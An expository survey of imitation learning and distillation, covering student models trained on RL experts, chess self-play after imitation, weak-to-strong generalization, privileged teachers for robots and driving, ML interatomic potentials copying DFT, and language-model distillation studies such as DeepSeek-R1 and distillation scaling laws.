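The experts in the first four tasks were networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions earn. These experts were imperfect, so a student could do better. The algebra expert had the correct answers, so no student could have beaten it.

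These figures are for the best student found so far in each run, so they are more favorable than figures for the last student would be. Sun and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs for Cart-pole and Acrobot, but only five for Walker and Hopper.

For Walker and Hopper, the expert finished each run, and the student learned from the rewards actually collected. For Cart-pole and Acrobot, the student learned from the expert network's predictions of future reward. An expert of that type normally takes the action it scores highest. If this one did, its scores could not have led the student to a better action, so the student's gains on those two tasks may have another cause, such as selecting the best student by its actual reward.

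The expert's values also made learning much faster. In Acrobot, a network that starts with random parameters almost never earns a reward within 200 steps, so it usually has nothing to learn from. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on this task in 6 of 10 runs.

### Self-play after imitation

In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues reversed the order by taking a model already trained to imitate, the Leela transformer rated 2374, and then training it on the task. They identify two ways in which learning to predict a search is the wrong preparation for playing without one.

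One mismatch is that the training target, the share of a search that goes to each move, is only a rough guide to which move will win most often for a player that can't search. Miłosz and colleagues cite studies of a smaller Leela network that often found the winning move in its middle layers but replaced it with a safer one in its last layers.

The other mismatch is that the network reaches different positions from those it trained on, because the training games came from a player that searched and the network plays without searching. The kart-driving student had the same mismatch.

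Self-play addresses both problems, because the network learns from the results of its own moves in positions it reaches by itself. Let v(s) be its estimate of the chance of winning from position s, plus half the chance of a draw. If a move leads to position s′, where the opponent is to move, the network computes

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s).

If v(s) is 0.50 and the opponent's estimate after the move is 0.40, then A = (1 − 0.40) − 0.50 = 0.10, so training makes the move more likely. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the estimate.

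If left alone, this process can collapse, because once the network stops playing a move, it cannot learn that the move is good. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves to which the original network gave a high probability. The penalty is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all legal moves, where p is a move's original probability and q is its new one. A move's term is about 0.03 if its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.27, and about 1.4 if it falls to 0.003. Without any such safeguard, a single sequence of four opening moves ended up with 99.9 per cent of the network's probability.

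After 2,000 training steps, the best version was 16.6 Elo points stronger than the original, give or take 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Part of its lead is probably luck, because it was the best of many versions. It improved on the imitator, but nothing in the study suggests that it caught up with the evaluator, which was Leela's network with a full search.

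Puzzle results predicted these gains poorly. The self-play version that solved the most puzzles (94.9 per cent, against 93.9 for the original) was no stronger than the original in games. It had been trained with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. With a much larger bonus, a network still solved 83 per cent of a smaller set of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games. The network that became weaker after training on puzzles alone had practised on positions from other players' games. A puzzle tests a few moves in a position chosen because it has a clear solution, while a game requires sound moves in dozens of ordinary positions.

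Self-play mostly promoted moves that the network had nearly chosen already. The original network picked a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, and the version with the penalty corrected 1,595 of these errors. It corrected about 41 per cent of the errors where the original had given the right move a probability above 30 per cent, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5 per cent.

### Knowledge the student already has

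If a student already has most of the knowledge a task requires, even a poor evaluator may be enough to bring it out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new questions, then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a separate copy of the larger model on correct answers to set a ceiling for its performance.

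Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 60 per cent of the gap.

With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap on a set of language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when they differed from the teacher's labels, raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Larger students were also less likely than smaller ones to repeat their teacher's mistakes.

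Other tasks gave weaker results. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of it. The language tasks may also have been unusually favourable, because GPT-4's training text probably included many examples of people doing similar things. A student would lack that advantage on a task that goes beyond anything in its training text.

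Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved an error bound that helps explain how a student can improve on its labels. The bound applies when the student predicts numbers, its class of functions contains the true function, and any average of two functions in the class is also in the class. The student's average squared error is then at most the teacher's average squared error minus the average squared difference between their predictions.

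For example, suppose four positions each have a true value of 50, and the student always gives all four the same score. The teacher scores them 50, 70, 55 and 65, for an average squared error of 162.5. The single score that best fits these is their mean, 60, so the student's average squared error is 100. The difference, 62.5, equals the average squared disagreement between student and teacher. The student has averaged out the teacher's inconsistency but kept the teacher's tendency to score 10 points too high on average.

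*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student need not be a large pretrained model to surpass its teacher. The teachers and students were simple networks with a random first layer, and the student had more units. It could beat its teacher if training stopped before it had also learned to reproduce the teacher's errors.

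Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models gained more from a weak teacher whose strengths differed from their own. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, which would leave a student less to gain from a weak teacher. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that a strong student often did worse than its weak teacher when the teacher had to label data unlike its own training data.

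## Robots and scientific models trained on slower or better-informed experts

Stockfish and its student get the same chess position, and Stockfish's main advantage is that it searches. In robotics, the expert often has information that the student will never have, such as a complete map or the exact speed of every nearby car. In science, the expert is often a calculation that takes hours. Developers copy these experts because a real robot lacks the information the expert needs, and a simulation with a million steps would take too long if each step took hours.

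### A planner with the whole map

A robot can find a route past obstacles by keeping a list of positions it knows it can reach. It repeatedly picks one, checks which moves from there are free of obstacles, and adds the new positions to the list, until it reaches the goal. Checking moves is slow, so it should pick positions that lead to the goal in as few checks as possible. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Scherer (2017), in *Learning Heuristic Search via Imitation*, trained a network to choose these positions.

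The evaluator was a "clairvoyant" planner with the complete map. It worked backwards from the goal using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and a single run gave the cost-to-go from every position. The student received only 17 numbers about a candidate position and the search so far, such as the distance to the goal and to the nearest obstacle already found.

The training method, SAIL, is a version of AggreVaTe that collects 50 examples from each search. The planner makes some of the choices in the search and the student makes the rest. Each example comes from a random moment in the search and pairs what the student could see about a random candidate position with the planner's cost-to-go from there.

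The team used 200 training maps and 15 rounds, then measured how much searching each method needed on 100 new maps. On maps whose walls had alternating gaps, SAIL's search effort was 0.039 on a scale that runs up to 1, where lower is better. A student that learned from the same kind of label, but only from the planner's own searches, scored 0.432. The planner never runs into a dead end, so its searches probably taught the student little about getting out of one. On maps of scattered obstacles, the difference was small, at 0.036 against 0.043. SAIL did best on seven of the eight sets of maps, but it doesn't account for the length of the route it finds.

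The planner's labels depend on parts of the map that the student can't see. A student trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict the average label over the maps that match what it has seen so far. Suppose position A has a cost-to-go of 10 on half of those maps and 50 on the other half, while position B always has 25. The planner would choose A on half the maps. The student predicts 30 for A and 25 for B, so it chooses B, which is sensible given what it has observed.

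But these averages are too optimistic, because each one assumes that a planner with the whole map takes over after the next step. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar planner to teach a student which parts of a possible route to check first, and notes that the planner's values are an upper bound on what the best student could achieve.

### The imitation gap

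This optimism can do real harm when the student needs to find something out before it acts. Suppose there are two doors. Opening the safe one is worth 10 points and opening the other costs 10. A sign shows which is which, but reading it costs 1 point. Waiting costs half a point and reveals nothing. The expert already knows which door is safe, so these are its action-values:

| Action | Left door is safe | Right door is safe | Average |
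|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Open the right door | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Read the sign | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The expert always walks straight through the safe door, so it never shows the student that it should read the sign first. The student's best option is to read the sign, which would score 9. A student that copies the expert's actions opens each door half the time and scores 0 on average. A student that learns the expert's values does no better. It prefers waiting to reading the sign, and it keeps waiting because waiting gives it no new information.

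SAIL mostly avoids this problem. Its student can only choose which position to expand next, and no single choice reveals much more about the map than the others. According to the 2017 paper, the method should work in such cases but may not suit tasks in which the student has to seek out information.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines the imitation gap as the difference between the expert's policy and the policy the student learns by imitation. The paper proves that a student that imitates as well as its inputs allow will choose each action with the expert's average probability across all the situations that look the same to the student.

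In one example, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the student starts in the middle. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. The student learns to step left or right at random whenever it can't see an end. If the corridor runs 20 squares each way and the student can see one square ahead, it will take 361 steps on average to come within sight of an end, while walking steadily in one direction would take 19. In experiments with a two-dimensional version, students did nearly as well as possible when the expert could see only as far as they could, but much worse when it could see even slightly farther.

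Another task has several doors. One needs a code and gives a reward of 1. The rest are unlocked, but only one of them, chosen anew each time, gives 2, and the others give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. With four doors, a student that copies the teacher opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and scores −2/3 on average, whereas always entering the code would score 1. In the experiments, imitation alone scored −0.59. Training on rewards alone scored 0, probably because the student almost never found the code by chance. Standard combinations of the two methods scored −0.17 at best.

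### Learning when not to imitate

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, scored 1, the highest expected score for a student without the teacher's knowledge. ADVISOR adds a second output to the student's network to predict the teacher's action from what the student can see. The student imitates the teacher where this prediction is good and learns from rewards where it is poor.

The weight on imitation is exp(−αd), where d measures how far the prediction is from the teacher's choice and α is a setting. If the teacher always takes the same action in a given situation, and the second output gives that action probability p, the weight is p^α. With α = 4, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.96, and a probability of one-third gives a weight of 0.012.

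The benefit was less consistent in realistic 3D buildings. When the student had to reach a given point, ADVISOR succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for imitation and 79 per cent for rewards alone. When it had to find a particular kind of object, ADVISOR succeeded 30 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for imitation and 32 per cent for rewards alone. But ADVISOR learned the second task faster, with twice the success rate of rewards alone after a tenth of the training.

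ADVISOR also needs a reward for each attempt, which the developer may not have. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead combines the expert's demonstrations with the developer's prior assumptions about the penalty for exploring. The student can then decide whether to follow the demonstrations or gather information first.

### A driving teacher that sees less

Another remedy is to give the teacher less information. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. The usual teacher there is PDM-Lite, a program of handwritten rules that reads the exact position and speed of every car and pedestrian from the simulator. The student must drive using cameras and lidar, which measures distances with a laser.

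The teacher may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, so in the student's data the car brakes for no visible reason. The teacher can also pass very close to other cars because it knows exactly how they are moving. A student that copies this with only a rough idea of their speeds is likely to crash.

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the teacher's rules so that it ignores cars, pedestrians and traffic lights that the student's cameras can't see. The new teacher also slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes for nearby hazards even if it could calculate that no collision will happen, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns across a junction.

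They then collected the same amount of data as before on the same roads and trained the same student design on it. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction.

| | Student's score with the old teacher | Student's score with the new teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Routes of about 2 km | 22.5 | 34.1 |
| Routes of about 150 m | 83.6 | 84.9 |

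The scores are averages over three training runs, and the gain on the long routes is well above the variation between runs. Both teachers scored 73 on the long routes, so the new one was no better a driver by this measure. It completed 93 per cent of each route on average, compared with the old teacher's 100, but had fewer or milder infractions. The student therefore seems to have improved because the new teacher was easier to copy.

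The team also gave the student more data, more sensors and a clearer description of its route. The best version scored 62 on the long routes, but a large gap remained. On routes of about 12 km in a town outside its training data, the student scored only 4.0 on a distance-adjusted version of the score, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5. Training on that town as well raised the student's score to 14.7, so unfamiliar streets explain only part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to behavioural cloning, and suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as a next step.

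Developers of walking robots use DAgger with better-informed teachers. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), the teacher has a height map of the ground, while the student has a depth camera. The teacher controls the robot at the start of training, and its share of the decisions falls steadily to zero.

*SOLO* (2026) describes privileged teachers as the standard recipe for walking robots, but finds that students are still fragile on long runs. It adds a reward for avoiding actions that lead the student and teacher to disagree at the next step. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), like the driving study, limits the teacher's inputs to what the student can infer. It acknowledges that a better-informed teacher would learn faster and perform better, but the student could not reproduce what that teacher did. During the teacher's training, a separate network that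 estimates values still receives the extra information. This causes no imitation gap because the student never copies that network.

### Copying a slow calculation

Chemists often want to know how a group of atoms will move or react. Their main tool is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates the energy of the group, and the force on each atom, from the behaviour of the electrons. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes about eight times as long. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a student model that predicts DFT's results directly from the positions and types of the atoms.

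Each DFT calculation provides many labels. For 50 atoms, it gives one energy and 150 force components, three for each atom. The forces show how the energy would change if any atom moved slightly, so the student learns about alternatives to the current arrangement, as it would from scores for every legal move in chess.

*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest collections of such labels. Its training set contains 140.6 million calculations covering 83 elements and groups of up to 350 atoms. The whole dataset took 6.6 billion hours of processor-core time, or about 45 hours per calculation, compared with the 50 milliseconds Stockfish took for each of its chess scores. Berkeley Lab, which led the project with Meta, estimates that 1,000 ordinary laptops would have needed more than 50 years to do the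 calculations.

After that initial computation, the student runs 10,000 times faster than DFT, according to Berkeley Lab. In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained a family of students on OMol25 and four other datasets, almost 500 million examples in all. A small version can evaluate a system of 1,000 atoms 24 times a second on one graphics processor, so a simulation with a million steps takes about 12 hours. With DFT, the same simulation would take more than a century even if each step took only an hour.

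The students' accuracy depends on what they predict. The table below gives the average error relative to DFT, in thousandths of an electronvolt, for UMA-M, a larger and more accurate version. The last column gives Wood and colleagues' rough guide to the accuracy that practical work requires.

| Test data | Average error | Useful accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out solid materials, energy per atom | 18.2 | 10–20 |
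| Familiar catalysts, energy of binding a molecule | 31.8 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar catalysts, energy of binding a molecule | 45.5 | 100 |
| Molecules with new chemical formulas, total energy | 59.9 | 43 |
| Proteins containing metals, total energy | 55.0 | 43 |
| Unfamiliar metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals), energy of binding a molecule | 294.1 | 100 |

The error rises by more than 40 per cent with unfamiliar catalysts but is still small enough to be useful. With unfamiliar porous crystals, it is almost three times too large. The average error over many kinds of chemistry could still be low despite the failure on these crystals.

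Some other failures resemble the imitation gap, because the student lacks information that the calculation uses. The same arrangement of atoms can have different energies depending on its electric charge and its spin, which is determined by how many electrons are unpaired. A student that receives only the positions and types of the atoms predicts the same energy whatever the charge and spin. Levine and colleagues therefore added total charge and spin to the inputs. Even so, UMA-M's error for the energy difference between spin states was 7.7 kilocalories per mole, whereas chemists usually aim for about 1. Larger students reduced such errors by only about a quarter.

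Distance between atoms causes a similar difficulty. Many of these students pass no information directly between atoms more than 6 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), but DFT accounts for forces over longer distances. When Levine and colleagues pulled molecules apart, one small student's error was 0.5 kilocalories per mole within that range and 4.5 beyond it. A newer student's error beyond that range was 0.7.

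### Errors the student inherits

All these figures compare the student with DFT, but DFT is an approximation. It has to estimate part of the interaction between electrons, and different versions do this differently. A student that matched one version perfectly would also reproduce its errors.

*Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing both DFT and the models trained on it with laboratory experiments. PBE is a widely used version of DFT, and r²SCAN is a more recent one. The lattice constant is the distance at which a crystal's structure repeats, and the atomisation energy is the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms.

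| | Error in lattice constants (ångströms) | Error in atomisation energies (electronvolts per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| PBE calculation | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Student trained on PBE | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Student trained on r²SCAN | 0.03 | 0.43 |

For lattice constants, the PBE student was as inaccurate as PBE itself, so more PBE labels would not help. A student that learned from r²SCAN had less than half the error. For atomisation energies, the student added a large error of its own. Kellner and colleagues attribute this error to the training data, which mostly describe solid materials, while the test also depends on the energies of isolated atoms.

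Some versions of density functional theory (DFT) leave out dispersion, a weak attraction between atoms. When Kellner and colleagues simulated liquid arsenic, models trained on three such versions became unstable, and the team attributed this to the missing dispersion. Testing those models against more calculations from the same versions of DFT would not have exposed the problem.

To estimate the error against reality, the team trained five students on five versions of DFT. They used measurements of 222 molecules and 44 solids to decide how much weight to give each student and how much uncertainty their disagreements implied. They then simulated 21 liquids, and the students' accuracy differed widely for most of them. The estimated uncertainty was generally larger where the prediction was further from the measured density. The combined model was therefore useful for identifying which predictions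 to distrust, although it was no more accurate than the best single student.

Miret, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough*, argue that the field relies too heavily on DFT for training data and should use more accurate simulations. That would reduce the error models inherit from DFT, but more accurate calculations usually take more compute, so the same amount of compute would produce fewer labels.

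### When the experimenter owns the expert

The students in these examples learn from the expert's outputs, as they would from a closed AI system, but the researchers have far more control over the expert. Nguyen and colleagues could rewrite their driving teacher because they had its code. Levine and colleagues found that typical DFT settings made the energies and forces slightly inconsistent with each other. The inconsistencies were large enough to matter compared with the best students' errors, so the team ran more precise calculations.

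A developer who can only send queries to a commercial model can't make such changes. They may not know what hidden instructions or documents influenced an answer, and they can't make the model more precise than its owner allows. The owner can also replace the model, so the same query may give a different answer next month, whereas a DFT calculation repeated with the same software and settings should give practically the same result.

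Developers can still check the expert against reality for some tasks. They can run a program that a language model has written, or compare the model's answer to a sum with the correct one. A model's score for the quality of an essay is much harder to check, because no laboratory measurement can show whether the score is right.

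## Experiments that train language models on another model's answers

Commercial language models usually return only text. The student is usually a language model too, and has already learned a great deal from other text before training on the teacher's answers. This makes it hard to tell what the teacher adds, and researchers have disagreed about it since 2023.

### The standard procedure

Most experiments follow the same steps:

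1. Choose a set of prompts, such as competition problems or questions from users.
2. Send each prompt to the teacher and save its answer, including any written reasoning.
3. Throw out the bad examples.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training, in this case to predict the teacher's text.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual filter for questions with known answers, which keeps an example only if the teacher's final answer is correct. This filter doesn't check the steps, so it can keep a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer.

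*MI-Distillation* (2026) gives the student's loss as −Σ log p(R_i | q_i), where q_i is a prompt, R_i is the teacher's text, and p is the probability the student assigns to that text. The student predicts one token at a time, so p is the product of the token probabilities. If the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the tokens of a three-token answer, then p = 0.36 and the loss for that answer is 1.02.

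Training a language model on another model's answers is behavioural cloning with tokens as the actions, so mistakes can accumulate, as they usually do with this method, once the student has to continue its own text. Some methods score the student's own answers instead.

### What text leaves out

Suppose a teacher model has written "The answer is" and gives 12 a probability of 60 per cent, 14 a probability of 30 per cent and 21 a probability of 10 per cent. If it then writes 12, its output doesn't show that 14 was much more likely than 21. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the full set of probabilities is 32,000 numbers, while the chosen token carries at most 15 bits of information.

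A developer could ask the same question 100 times and count the answers. The resulting estimate of the probability of the answer 14 would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true value. In that sense, training on text is a noisy version of training on probabilities. But counting works only near the start of an answer. After a few dozen tokens, two sampled answers have usually diverged, so the developer sees only one sampled next token for each later context.

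It is less clear how much a student model loses in practice by learning only from a teacher's text. Lim and colleagues trained a model of 360 million parameters in several ways and measured how closely its wording matched reference answers. It scored 23.6 after learning from the text of GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model. Learning from the probabilities of a much weaker teacher, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave a lower score of 22.7 with ordinary distillation but a higher score of 26.1 with a more elaborate method called MiniLLM. The weaker teacher had also learned from the same collection of human answers that supplied one of the five tests, which helps on a measure of word overlap.

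Text has some advantages over probabilities. Any model can learn from another's text, but models from different developers often split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. Text can also include the steps that led to an answer.

### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

In early 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported quality close to ChatGPT's own. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online.

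About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But more training data barely improved the ratings, and the results were very different on tests with known answers. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

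| What the student learned from | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT answers | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on broad conversations made both models worse at this test and didn't improve them on tests of coding or general knowledge, but it did change their style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13 per cent of the time. After 150 million tokens of training, it did so 81 per cent of the time, close to the 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, one student model gave a well-organised explanation that was completely wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

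The score may have fallen from 17 to 10 because the form of the model's answers changed, rather than because it forgot facts. The test requires an exact match with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to write conversational paragraphs may lose marks even when it knows the answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a mismatch of this sort. Some of the gain from the 6,000 factual questions may likewise have come from practice with the format, since ChatGPT wrote those questions to resemble the test.

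The team concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring that knowledge out. They recommended building better base models (the models developers start from) over collecting more imitation data. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting that data.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of attempts, checks and corrections before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a partly trained version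 of R1 wrote candidate answers for these examples, and DeepSeek selected the best and added material from other kinds of task.

In one experiment, DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy on the 800,000 examples and the other by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
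|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the distilled student solved about 22 and the other about 14. R1 scored 79.8%. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8% for the untrained base model. If the two papers' figures are comparable, distillation closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the base model and R1.

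The comparison shows that a smaller model can improve more by training on a large model's answers than by going through a long run of reinforcement learning itself. It doesn't show that imitation can replace reinforcement learning, because R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, had already been trained that way, and the comparison leaves out the compute this took.

The gains were also uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on AIME, three times the score of the commercial model GPT-4o. But it scored 33.8 on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9. In programming, it did much worse than GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench (16.9 against 32.9) but had a higher rating on problems from Codeforces, a competition site (954 against 759).

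Later tests make it unlikely that the students had just memorised old competition problems. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), R1's 7-billion-parameter student scored 46.5 on AIME 2024 and 43.1 on AIME 2026, a competition held a year after DeepSeek released the student. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, scored 5.4 on the 2026 problems.

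### How 920 examples could be enough

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with far less data. They sent R1 every AIME problem from 1983 to 2023, saved one answer to each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the resulting 920 examples. They compared this student with three models that other groups had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training problems | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Average length of AIME 2025 answers (tokens) |
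|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | none | 8.3 | 34.9 | 1,088 |
| SimpleRL | 8,000 | 10.2 | 48.4 | 1,298 |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 32.9 | 48.7 | 6,610 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 9,522 |
| Student of R1 | 920 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 15,034 |

The student also improved on science questions, although all its training examples were mathematics problems. It wrote much longer answers than the other models, so part of its lead came from doing more work on each problem.

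So few examples can't have taught the student much new mathematics, and it probably didn't need much. The base model solved 16.8 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 46.9 per cent when at least one of eight attempts had to succeed, so it already had much of the ability but used it unreliably. That fits Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning, but they had underestimated how much ability fine-tuning could bring out in a strong enough base model.

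The training text also changed. A typical ChatGPT answer from 2023 presented conclusions, whereas an R1 answer shows how to try an approach, notice that it is failing and switch to another. *TraceForge* (2026) mentions two earlier projects that had moved in this direction. Distilling Step-by-Step used a teacher's explanations as an extra training target, and Orca learned from explanations by larger models.

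Style and ability are hard to separate in this kind of reasoning. Hu and colleagues found that R1 and its student often wrote words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", while DAPO almost never did. When they blocked the student from using these words, its scores fell but remained comparable. It also found other ways to express doubt or change its approach, so it had evidently learned more than a set of phrases.

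Checkable answers had a less direct role. R1 got 85.4 per cent of the 920 problems right, and Hu and colleagues kept the other 134 or so in the training data. The student still did well, so filtering for correct answers was not essential here. Checkable answers mattered more earlier, when DeepSeek used them to reward the teacher. They also make the results easier to trust than the crowd workers' ratings, because a confident tone does not raise a model's AIME score.

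The base models, the reasoning in the data and the kinds of task all changed between 2023 and 2025, so comparing the two studies can't show how much each change contributed.

### Students that see less of the reasoning

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) isolates the effect of including reasoning in the training data for models that carry out tasks on websites. A student trained on the teacher's actions and full written reasoning completed 41.5 per cent of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark, compared with 33.6 per cent for one trained on the actions alone. The paper suggests that reasoning cut off after a few hundred characters may be worse than none, because the student learns to stop mid-thought.

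In another run, the teacher was Gemini 3 Pro with a larger thinking budget, and the student completed only 24.4 per cent. The teacher's visible reasoning was no longer than before. The paper's hypothesis is that more of the teacher's reasoning was hidden and the visible part was a summary, which taught the student less. But this student also did worse than the one trained without any reasoning, so missing steps alone can't explain the result. Either summaries mislead a student, or the teacher's actions had also become harder to copy.

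*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) found a different benefit from reasoning. Its students were copies of the teacher cut to half the size, which had damaged their general knowledge. Training that included the teacher's reasoning restored some of it, even though the training data covered a specific task. In one set-up, however, the probabilities that the student gave to its answers became more accurate at first and then less accurate as the amount of reasoning data grew.

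*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) offers suggestive evidence that a student picks up its teacher's way of reasoning. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter teacher, itself a student of R1, and measured which sentences each model attended to most when reading 128 of the teacher's solutions. The two models agreed more on these sentences after training than before. However, two models can focus on the same sentences when reading and still reason differently when writing. Ramesh and colleagues also found that successful students did not always reproduce their teacher's steps.

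### A formula for the student's performance

If a developer can choose between teachers, the strongest one seems the obvious choice. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that it is often the wrong one. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of text. Their measure was cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next token of real text, so lower is better. They fitted this formula to the results:

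L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The remaining letters are positive constants estimated from the experiments.

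Everything after the first L_T measures how far the student falls short of its teacher. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text. The other factors grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving a weak teacher still helps the student, because the teacher improves by more than the gap grows. Beyond some point, the gap grows faster than the teacher improves, and the student gets worse.

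As an example with invented numbers, suppose the teacher is strong enough for the square bracket to be about 1, and let the shortfall be 4/L_T². A teacher with a loss of 2.5 then produces a student with a loss of 2.5 + 0.64 = 3.14. Lowering the teacher's loss to 2.0 lowers the student's to 3.00, but lowering the teacher's further, to 1.6, raises the student's to 3.16.

Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. The turning point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with L̃_S, and therefore on how well each model can learn, not just on their sizes. A teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. As the student gets larger, the best teacher for it gets stronger.

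The formula predicted losses to within about 1 per cent. However, some students in the experiments were better than their teachers, which the formula can never predict because its second term is always positive.

The team also found that, given enough text or computation, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation. Distillation was more efficient only when the text or computation stayed below a limit that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or would have other uses. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher should therefore train it directly.

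These students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary web text during their initial training, so the formula's constants don't carry over to fine-tuning an existing model on a few thousand written answers.

### Strong teachers and long answers

The general pattern reappears with text. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion. R1 was often a poor teacher for a model with 3 billion parameters. A weak teacher could also fail with a strong student, and teachers from unfamiliar model families often did badly. The paper found no simple rule for matching students with teachers by size or family.

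The cause may differ from the one in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments. A strong reasoning model tends to write long solutions, and length itself can be a problem. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites studies in which small students learned better from short solutions and got much worse after training on even a small amount of long material. Students can also inherit a teacher's habit of reasoning for longer than necessary, according to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026).

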